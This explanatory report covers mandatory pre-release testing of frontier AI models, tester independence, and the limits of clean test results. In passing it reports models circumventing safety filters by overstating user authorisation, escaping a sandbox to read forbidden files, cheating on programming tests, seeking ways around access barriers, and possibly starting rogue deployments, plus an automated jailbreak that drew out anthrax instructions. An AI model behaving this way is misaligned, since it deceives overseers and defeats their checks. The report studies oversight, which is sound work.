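# Mandatory testing of AI models before release, and the independence of testers paid by developers

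## What is testing before release, and who does it?

Pre-deployment testing is the measurement of an AI model's abilities, behaviour and safeguards before its developer offers the model to outside users. It matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Several laws set the threshold at more than 10^26 computing operations used in training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead uses performance, and includes any model no more than a year behind the best. Developers do most of the testing themselves, but they also let small research organisations, government institutes and companies that sell testing as a service test their models. This was voluntary for years, but some governments are now making parts of the practice compulsory. In most of their schemes, the developer chooses and pays the outside tester.

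### From finished training to release

Anthropic, one of the leading developers, put a model through the usual stages before releasing it on 1 September 2026 under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is the version for everyone, with extra safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5.1 is the same model with some of those safeguards loosened, for users Anthropic has vetted. A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for this model records what happened before the launch and runs to more than 200 pages.

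Anthropic first trained the model on a large mix of internet text, other datasets and material generated by other models, then trained it further to behave as an assistant. The company saved copies during training, which it calls snapshots. Another version, called "helpful-only", had no safeguards. Testers want such a version because they can learn very little about a model's knowledge of pathogens if it declines to discuss them.

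Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. They ranged from programming to how the model handled requests for harmful help. Staff were already using the model in their work, and Anthropic monitored that use. In fewer than 0.01% of the cases it monitored, the model did things such as working around a safety filter, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised.

Outside testers then evaluated the model. One was METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI systems. It looked at how far the model could do AI research itself. METR had ten business days of access through an API, an interface that lets outside software send requests to a model, and could read the model's written reasoning as well as its answers (METR, 2026). It set the model a few tasks, including an open-ended research project that ended with a written report. But METR based its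 assessment mainly on other evidence, much of it supplied by Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic employee. An outside evaluation that relies this heavily on the developer's own account can still be serious work, but a reader who sees only the words "independent evaluation" would probably not guess how much of the evidence came from the developer.

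METR drafted a summary of its findings, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR approved the final version that went into the system card, and it took no payment. The card also includes another finding from outside testing. A partner saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which a test runs, and read files it was not supposed to reach. Anthropic rated the incident low in severity.

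Anthropic made the decision to release the model. It judged the results against its own Responsible Scaling Policy, a frontier AI framework, meaning a developer's published rules for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known chemical or biological weapon but, "with some uncertainty", that it could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind of weapon. It also raised its estimate of the risk that the model's own misbehaviour would cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low". Anthropic writes that the outside evaluators' input "contributes" to the launch decision, which is less than a power to veto it.

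Developers may still release a model after a worrying test result. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the company's first model to reach the level of hacking ability that its own framework labels Critical. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the model can, with the right tools, find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI responded to the result by strengthening the model's protections, and then released it.

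Anthropic released its next version within ten weeks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) is dated 9 November and again presents one model in two forms. METR (2026) published an outside evaluation the same day, consisting of observations from 23 September on an early snapshot. The public therefore learned what METR had seen only when the model was on sale.

### Abilities, tendencies and safeguards

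Testers look for three different things in a model, and a good result on one says little about the others.

A model's dangerous abilities are those that could cause harm, whether someone misuses the model or it acts harmfully on its own. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, measures hacking ability with a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. In the spring of 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could finish it much faster, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The hard part of such a test is elicitation, the effort to bring out everything the model can do, because testers who make too little effort will underestimate the model. IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that a model's score increasingly depends on the software around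 it, so evaluators have to experiment to find the set-up in which it performs best.

Behavioural tendencies are what a model does without being asked. When METR (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of programming tasks, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task it put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests, and in another it extracted source code that revealed the expected answer. The cheating was a finding in itself, but it also meant that METR could not say with any confidence how well the model would have done without cheating.

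Safeguards are meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. They include training the model to refuse, filtering requests and answers, and checking who the user is. Testers look for weaknesses in safeguards by trying to get past them. The New York Times watched four experts at the AI Security Institute ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused, but after they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts, it eventually produced a list of equipment and a recipe. The institute passes such findings to the developer, which tries to fix the weakness.

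Fable and Mythos, the two forms of Anthropic's model, have the same underlying abilities, so a measurement of the model's knowledge of viruses holds for both. But a finding that Fable's filters stop a certain kind of request may not hold for Mythos.

### A test, an audit and a certificate

Testing a model, auditing a company and issuing a certificate serve different purposes, though public debate often conflates them.

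A test measures particular properties of a model. In its summary on Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, METR (2026) explains that it was collecting evidence about the model's ability to do AI research. The work "was not meant to verify claims about compliance with any specific threshold" in Anthropic's policies. METR also did not try to assess any particular alignment properties, meaning whether the model behaves as its makers intend.

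An audit checks whether a company's practices and claims meet a stated standard. The auditor may read internal records, interview staff and look at how the company makes safety decisions, and may or may not test a model. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should examine the company because testing a single model misses much of the risk. For example, thieves can steal a model, or a developer can use a dangerous model internally for months without releasing it.

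METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises its first Frontier Risk Report, for which METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to unpublished information about how the companies used them. METR concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not hide a large one from a company that was actively looking. For risks from misaligned models, METR considers periodic assessments like this much more promising than checking a single model at its public release. The assessment estimated risk rather than checking the companies against a standard, so the word "audit" describes it only loosely.

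Buck Shlegeris, of the research group Redwood Research, divides the field differently. Some outsiders generate facts, for instance by testing a model for dangerous abilities, while others analyse evidence, such as a company's case for the safety of its own model. Shlegeris thinks the two jobs call for different skills and doubts that one organisation should do both. He finds it "pretty weird" that widely cited papers, including *Frontier AI Auditing*, so often conflate them. His complaint is fair about the skills, but the jobs are not really independent, because an analyst needs to be able to tell a good test from a bad one.

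A certificate is a formal statement that a model or company meets a standard, issued by an outside body with the authority to decide. None of the METR reports described here is a certificate. After evaluating GPT-5.6 Sol, METR warned readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight", because OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that OpenAI's review did not change any of the evaluation's conclusions. An approval requirement goes further than a certificate, barring a model from sale until an outside body has cleared it. A developer's announcement that outsiders have tested its model therefore does not by itself show that the model met a standard, or that the testers had one to apply.

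Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for audits, based on how much an audit can establish. At the lowest level, which describes the best current practice, the auditor takes much of the company's information on trust. At the highest, the auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company. The top two levels are not yet feasible.

### First, second and third parties

A first-party check is one that a developer carries out on its own model. A second-party check is one by a customer, such as a bank that tries out a model before buying it. A third-party check is one by an evaluator or auditor that is neither the developer nor one of its customers.

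Developers know their models best and have access that nobody else has, but they also have a launch date to meet. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on internal safety teams to narrow their scope or sign off early, as well as groupthink, in which a close-knit team stops voicing its doubts. Outside testers avoid most of these problems but often have too little access. Brundage and colleagues report that pre-deployment tests by the British and American government institutes still found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

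The term "third party" describes who does the testing, not who pays for it, so a firm whose only income is fees from the developers it tests still counts as a third party.

### The outside testers

The field is small. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) runs mainly on donations and accepts no money from AI companies, though it accepts free use of their models. It has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model pursues aims that it hides from its overseers. Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* mentions Apollo's recent test of how often that model falsified data.

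The UK's AI Security Institute is the largest of the testers named here for which figures are public, with more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. It tests leading models before and after release but has no regulatory power. The New York Times reports that its researchers receive no information about how the top models are trained, but the institute says it has "privileged access" to companies' development approaches.

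Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its remit is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to concentrate on cyberattacks and on biological and chemical weapons (NIST, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*). In May 2026 it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (NIST, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*). Its arrangements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from 2024, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

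CAISI has agreements with most of the leading American developers but very little money. Congress allots it $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. In November, according to an Associated Press report carried by ABC News (2026), *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Officials there had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. IFP puts CAISI's funding for the 2026 fiscal year at about $15 million, because it also counts a government loan, and estimates that the center would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI plan.

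The remaining testers are commercial firms. Specialists such as Irregular and Gray Swan attack models and their safeguards for a fee. Older testing businesses are taking an interest too. For example, someone from UL Solutions, which tests consumer and industrial products, co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing*. If outside checks become a general legal requirement, firms like these will presumably do much of the new work, because the nonprofits and government institutes are too small to do it all.

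### A contract up for renewal

Suppose a developer hires one of these firms for two weeks to attack the safeguards of its next model. On the ninth day, an engineer finds a way of wording requests that gets the model to give instructions for making a nerve agent about one time in five. The launch is a week away. Everyone involved knows that the firm's contract ends at the end of the quarter and that the developer is its biggest client.

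This case raises two questions. The first is whether outside testing can give enough confidence to justify releasing a powerful model. Nine days of attacks found a hole, but it may not be the worst one. If the fortnight had turned up nothing, that might not have been a good reason for the developer to go ahead. A shallow test is weak evidence even if the firm reports it candidly. The second question is whether anyone can believe a tester whom the tested company pays. The firm could report the finding as the engineer saw it. But however good the engineer is, the firm could also call the finding an "edge case", or agree to test again after a quick repair and mention only the second result.

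## Where is outside testing required, and who chooses and pays the tester?

No American AI law in force in December 2026 would have required that developer to hire the testing firm. American rules and proposals mostly call instead for an audit of the company once or twice a year, and no release has to wait for the result. The developer generally chooses and pays the auditor, an arrangement known as the client-pays model.

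The leading American example is the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), or SB 315, which became law in July. A federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would extend the Illinois audit requirement nationwide and add a stricter review for the largest companies. Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors. Only the European Union and China generally require a test of the model itself before release, and their rules are very different.

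| Instrument | Status | What the tester checks | Before release? | Who chooses the tester | Who pays | Who sees the result | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026, audits from 2028 | Company | No, yearly | Developer | Developer | State and public, with redactions | No |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | In force since January 2026; takes effect January 2027 | No compulsory outside check | – | – | – | Public sees whether the developer used outside evaluators | No |
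| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to complying with a binding law | Model | Yes, with two exceptions | Developer | Developer, normally | EU's AI Office | Not the evaluator, but the European Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| China's rules for generative AI services | In force since August 2023 | Model's answers and training data | Yes | Developer for the first assessment, then officials test | Developer, then the state | Regulator | Yes, for services to the public |
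| FRONTIER Act, annual audit | Bill | Company | No, yearly | Developer | Developer | Government and public, with redactions | No |
| FRONTIER Act, licensed reviewer | Bill | Company, including its handling of model risks | No, at least every six months | Developer, from a licensed pool | Developer, presumably | Government and developer together; public with redactions | Not the reviewer, but the Secretary of Commerce can in an emergency |
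| June 2026 executive order and CAISI agreements | Voluntary | Model | Yes | Government tests | Government | Government and developer | No |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, auditor due by 31 December 2026 | Company's controls | No | Developer | Developer | Committee of the company's board | No |

### Illinois and the annual audit

SB 315 applies to "large frontier developers", companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations. Under the version before the state Senate in May 2026, these companies must publish and comply with a frontier AI framework from 1 January 2028. The framework deals with catastrophic risk, which the bill defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm in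 which the model plays one of a few roles, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control.

Once a year the company must hire a third party to audit its compliance. The auditor reports whether the company has "substantially complied" and describes any material departures from the rules and the reasons for them. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have the power to do their job.

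The developer writes many of the rules that the auditor applies. The Act lists the topics that a framework must cover, including the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds. A developer can therefore pass by complying fully with an undemanding framework, while one with a more ambitious framework may have to explain a lapse in public.

The auditor does not have to test a model either. The company must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and must state in the report it publishes with each new model how far outside evaluators took part, but the Act sets no minimum for their involvement. After the nerve-agent finding, the developer would have to summarise its own assessment of catastrophic risks by launch day, and it could not lawfully make a materially false statement about them. But the Act's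 audit and disclosure rules would not require it to fix the problem before launch unless its own framework did.

Under the Illinois rules, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor, but neither the payment nor its size may depend on the result. The auditor must disclose any conflicts of interest among its staff and explain how it manages them.

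These rules would stop a firm from owning shares in its client or collecting a bonus for a clean report. They would do little to stop a developer from replacing a strict auditor with a milder one when a contract ends, because the switch does not make any payment conditional on a result, even if everyone in the trade understands the reason for it. The Act does not define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a firm that earns 40% of its income from one developer has such an interest. On the usual reading, which covers things like shares and loans, it would not.

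Illinois requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards" and have access to technical experts in the safety of frontier models. Financial auditors have such standards, including detailed rules on independence, but frontier AI has no settled equivalent. Bramwell (2026) argues in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the statute describes a profession that does not exist. It is also still "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). Illinois has only about a year before the first audits are due.

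An auditor has access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer may impose security rules, such as a ban on copying documents or taking notes, or a requirement to read everything on its premises. Some of these rules are sensible, since a leaked account of a model's weaknesses could help an attacker, but an auditor who cannot keep notes will find it hard to defend an unwelcome conclusion later.

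The company chooses and pays the auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, it publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The company makes the redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It has to describe and justify them as far as those concerns permit. Officials can ask for access to the report, but under the May text they also receive it with redactions.

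### The other states

California and New York have laws much like the Illinois one, but neither requires an audit. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework and, with each new frontier model, a report that states how far third-party evaluators were involved. An earlier version of the bill required an annual outside audit, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, follows California's law closely and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments removed a provision, in the version the legislature first passed, that barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under that provision, the developer would have been the first to judge whether its model created such a risk.

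Connecticut is instead piloting independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to judge whether an AI developer meets a public safety standard. The FRONTIER Act contains the most detailed plan for IVOs.

In 2023, seven companies promised the White House that independent experts would do part of their security testing, but they did not detail who would audit them, as O'Brien and Miller reported at the time. In 2024, California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required annual third-party audits.

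### Europe and China, where the test comes first

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act lets developers run these evaluations themselves. The provisions for outside evaluators are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused.

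Before putting a model on the market, a signatory must have qualified independent evaluators test it, in addition to its own staff, as part of the risk assessment. There are two exceptions. The first is for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full assessment. This mostly covers smaller and cheaper versions of existing models, because a model that clearly outperforms its predecessor would have difficulty qualifying. The second is for a signatory that looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call lasting 20 business days, but failed to appoint any. The signatory must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

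The second exception could matter a good deal because few evaluators can test a frontier model for dangerous biological capabilities, and the main ones have a queue of developers waiting. A company that releases a major version every few months may find that no suitable evaluator is free. It could then launch without an outside test and still comply with the Code, as long as it had genuinely searched for an evaluator.

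The developer chooses the evaluator and normally pays for the evaluation. It sends its risk assessment to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, along with any available reports from the evaluators. If there was no outside evaluation, the developer has to justify the omission. The office does not approve models, so a developer can release one without waiting for a reply. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on these models. It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can require the developer to restrict the model or take it off the European market. Such an order would most likely come after people have begun to use the model.

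China comes closer to an approval requirement. Its interim measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require a company to complete a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, if its public service could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice that covers any general chatbot. The company may do the assessment itself or hire an outside firm. Officials, whom the company neither chooses nor pays, then run their own tests, and the service cannot open to the public until it passes them.

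Chinese officials, however, are testing for different risks from those that concern the drafters in Illinois. The technical standard for the assessment calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and a model must give acceptable answers to at least 90% of a large sample. The first group of risks is content that violates "core socialist values", and others include discrimination, infringement of people's rights and commercial wrongdoing. A model could pass and still be very good at breaking into computer networks. The rules also leave out models that a company uses only internally. China has shown that a government can make developers wait for a test, but its experience provides much less evidence about whether such a test can catch catastrophic risks.

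### The FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte's bill, H.R. 9925, is the most elaborate American proposal. Its text dates from July 2026. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, when the current session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The bill has two main tiers, based on a company's revenue and AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. A "large" frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion. Very large developers must meet the duties of both tiers.

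Every large developer would hire an annual auditor on almost the same terms as in Illinois, with the same bans on financial interests and on tying the fee to the result. The main difference is that a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not make its own standards as weak as it liked. The drafting on redactions is unclear. One provision gives officials the redacted audit report, while another requires the developer to send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy of anything it publishes with redactions. If the second provision prevails, the federal government would see more than Illinois does.

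A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO. While the auditor checks whether the company followed its framework, the IVO has the harder job of judging whether the framework and everything around it are good enough. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for the model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both.

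That is a cost-benefit test, and it could permit large risks. Suppose a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected loss is $100 million, and a popular model might bring more than that in benefits within a week. Someone who thinks no company should run such a risk with other people's lives would want a different standard. The IVO would also have to estimate the probability, and the Under Secretary's rules would need to explain how.

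An IVO must report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time. By contrast, Anthropic could edit METR's summary on Claude Mythos 5.1 first. The bill's section on verification doesn't forbid an IVO from showing the developer a draft, but the developer would have no right to hold back the final version.

The developer then has 14 days to tell the IVO how it will correct any problems, and the IVO has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether the plan is adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the government its response and the IVO's opinion, and publish a redacted copy of the report. Officials can challenge redactions that look too broad, and can read the full report and its supporting material on request.

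Between reports, the IVO must give notice within seven days if new information means that an earlier favourable finding no longer holds. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the model's development, release or internal use by an emergency order that takes effect as soon as the developer receives it. If the testing firm in the earlier example had been working for an IVO, its nerve-agent finding might well have reached a government office before the launch. But the IVO would have had to decide whether a recipe that works one time in five counts as an "imminent" catastrophic risk, and the developer would have been its client.

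The developer chooses a licensed IVO. To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of its tests and methods. The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and would require IVOs to report their sources of funding. The bill explicitly bans fees that depend on the result for the annual auditor, but not for IVOs. It also doesn't cap what an IVO may earn from a single developer or stop a developer from switching IVOs. The Under Secretary could fill these gaps by regulation.

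The risk of losing its licence might keep an IVO honest. The Under Secretary must be able to revoke a licence if something compromises the IVO's independence, or if models it verified turn out to fall short of the standard. In the second case, the IVO can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. An IVO would therefore have good reason to document the problems it finds.

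The threat of lawsuits would put little extra pressure on an IVO to test carefully. The bill makes a licensed IVO immune from claims over catastrophes caused by the models it assessed, except for death or serious injury from wilful misconduct, which the victim has to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, perhaps no firm would take the work. But shareholders can sue an accountant who signs off false accounts, while an IVO would mainly have to worry about action by the Under Secretary.

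The drafters seem to expect trouble with independence. They ask the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, to report each year on the IVO market, including any threats to IVOs' independence from the industry. The first reviews would be some way off, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and existing very large developers would then have a year from the first suitable licence to engage an IVO.

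If the federal bill passed, Illinois could accept it in place of parts of its own law. The May text of the state's law lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state's emergency agency has designated as equivalent. One condition is that the federal law requires comparable independent audits.

### Two proposals that stalled

A Senate bill to set up an AI Safety Board would have provided for 45 days of access to a model before release, so the examination would have come before the launch rather than in the six months after it. Opponents blocked the bill in September 2026.

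Under California's SB 813, the state would have licensed private bodies to certify AI developers. Developers would not have needed a certificate to release a model, but those that got one would have gained some protection if someone later sued over harm from their models. The bill failed, though its central idea of a publicly licensed private body survives in Connecticut's pilot and the FRONTIER Act.

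### Voluntary access and the White House Accord

The American schemes for testing models before release are voluntary for now. An executive order of June 2026 provides for up to 30 days of government access to a model, and CAISI, the federal testing centre, works under agreements with developers. In both cases officials do the testing and taxpayers fund it, so the tester depends on the developer for access but not for income. A company that disliked the results could decline to take part next time.

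President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is his preferred name for AI, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signatories are Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk's AI company xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX.

The accord is two pages long, including a page of signatures. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and use, and ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external "auditor or evaluator". An independent board committee should receive reports from both and ensure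 that the company fixes the problems they find.

Because the commitment uses the word "or", a company could apparently meet it either by having someone attack a model for two weeks or by having someone read the minutes of its safety meetings. As in Illinois, the assessor examines the company's own controls, though Illinois at least has a rule on financial interests and fees, and a duty to publish. The accord calls the outside assessor "independent" but doesn't define the term.

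The companies have not taken on any legal duty either. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and, Mascellino reports, said that AI firms should police themselves. The accord states that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters that the accord was a start and not all the companies would ever do, but according to Duball, Trump still opposes federal legislation.

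*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates that the companies agreed to in early December, taken from a White House statement. By 31 December each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditor to finish. The order is also strange, because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has the standards that the auditor will presumably check. An auditor who starts that early could help improve the standards, but would then be a poor choice to judge them.

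Executives at two audit firms have criticised the accord. One is Avani Desai, whose firm Schellman sells assessments of AI companies' controls. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai imagines a firm that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. Readers may take the report for a general endorsement even if the main risks lay outside that scope, and they should doubt the firm's objectivity if it also helped to design the controls.

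The other critic, Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, argues for binding rules on auditors in *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026). He thinks such rules would protect the public and keep auditors who do the work properly from being "undercut by those who don't."

Both firms stand to gain from such rules, because established auditors would probably qualify easily and some cheaper competitors would not. There is reason to be wary of their views on who should qualify, but they are right that the accord does not define independence. Desai's proposed remedies include disclosing commercial ties before the work starts, publishing the methods and having someone independent review the assessor's quality. A developer could accept all of them and still choose its own auditor, pay the fee and decide next year whether to hire the same firm again.

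## How much can a passed test show about a model?

Even when an honest, independent tester finds nothing wrong with a model, the pass may mean very little. Its value depends on how hard the tester looked and how much the developer let it see.

### Counting clean trials

In the simplest kind of test, a tester sends a model n requests that it should refuse, and the model refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. Testers conventionally rule out any failure rate that would produce this result less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

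After 1,000 trials without a failure, the failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At that rate, 100 million uses of the model would produce about 300,000 failures. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the tester can't tell from this result. To rule out a rate above one in a million, the tester would need about three million trials without a failure. A script can send three million short questions, at some expense, but no tester will run three million trials of a task that takes an AI agent hours. A failure rate of 0.3% might be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but even one in a million might be too high if they are usable instructions for a pathogen.

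Test prompts also aren't a random sample of what the model will face after release, although the formula treats them as one. Testers often pick hard cases on purpose, so ordinary users may see fewer failures than the testers did. Attackers, however, look for whatever works. In the earlier example, the engineer's wording got nerve-agent instructions about one time in five. Ten tries with that wording would all fail only about 11% of the time, so anyone who has it can confirm the problem in minutes. Finding the wording is harder, and a thousand refusals of other wordings are weak evidence about whether it exists. The trials aren't really independent either, so a thousand rephrasings of one question may give the tester little more information than the first fifty did.

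OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) illustrates the limits of a clean test result. OpenAI gave its models the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and planted easier targets, which the models should have left alone, in the surrounding test infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That is strong evidence of an improvement, but OpenAI warns that the result is little evidence about other tasks, since the test covered only two planted services. In another OpenAI test, where the models met barriers such as a denial of access while doing office work, Astra looked for a way round in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol, so someone who had seen only the first test might have wrongly concluded that Astra respects limits.

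### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can learn more from a small sample by measuring how likely each prompt is to produce a failure. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this likelihood the prompt's elicitation probability. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that draws a refusal 999 times in 1,000 looks harmless in a single trial but has a 0.1% chance of drawing something else.

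Their method uses the ten test prompts with the highest probabilities to estimate how much worse the worst prompt would be in a larger sample. They convert each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme value theory suggests that the worst prompt's score in a sample of n prompts should rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of n. They fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of prompts expected after release.

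To check the forecasts, the researchers generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using versions of Anthropic's Claude 3 and 3.5 models. They then used small sets of prompts to predict the risk in large ones. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk in 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true risk. The figure was 72% over a wider range of forecasts about the single worst prompt, some of which started from only 100 prompts. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. Underestimates are the more dangerous mistake because they falsely reassure developers.

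If a forecast can be off by a factor of ten, a predicted rate of 1 in 10,000 could mean anything from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000. A developer can use such a forecast to predict that a problem will probably appear after launch, but not to certify a failure rate. Jones and colleagues also found that small risks add up even when no single prompt is dangerous. If 300,000 requests each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of producing a recipe, there is about a 95% chance that at least one of them will.

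The experiments never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, while popular models handle billions of requests a day. They also relied on the assumptions that test prompts and real prompts come from the same source, and that attackers don't change their approach when it fails. So the method helps with the problem of scale but doesn't address the problem of unrepresentative test prompts.

### When a low score reflects a weak effort

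Testers can also show that a model has a dangerous ability more easily than they can show that it lacks one. If a model breaks into a network during a test, it clearly has that ability, but if it fails, the tester learns only that it failed with the tools, instructions and amount of computation used in the test.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much the computation allowed in a test affects the result, counting computation in tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures hacking ability by how long a skilled human would need for the tasks that a model completes 80% of the time. The estimate for the best models was roughly two hours with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, and 14 hours with a limit of 50 million. A tester who stopped at the lower limit could have honestly reported that the best models could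 not reliably do a day's work for a hacker.

A fixed token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, because tasks that take humans longer also take models more tokens. Those are often the tasks that matter most for safety. No model finished AISI's 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network with fewer than 30 million tokens. Newer models also make better use of a large budget. Across the past year of releases, hacking ability rose about 60% faster when measured at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million, so a test that keeps its old limit will increasingly understate what new models can do.

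The effect of a larger token budget varies widely by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, compared the budgets typical of published tests with much larger ones. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens increased scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points. On Humanity's Last Exam, which covers expert knowledge in many fields, raising it from 64,000 to five million tokens added an average of 11.9 points. On both tests, the gains differed widely between models. On a medical benchmark and one of the two software benchmarks, the gain was only 0.3 points.

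This is partly because some published tests already use generous budgets. On TerminalBench, the other software benchmark, McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 1.3 points, but they started from the top of the usual range, about 7.3 million tokens. To tell whether a score is close to the model's limit, a reader needs to know the budget and, preferably, how the score changed as the budget grew.

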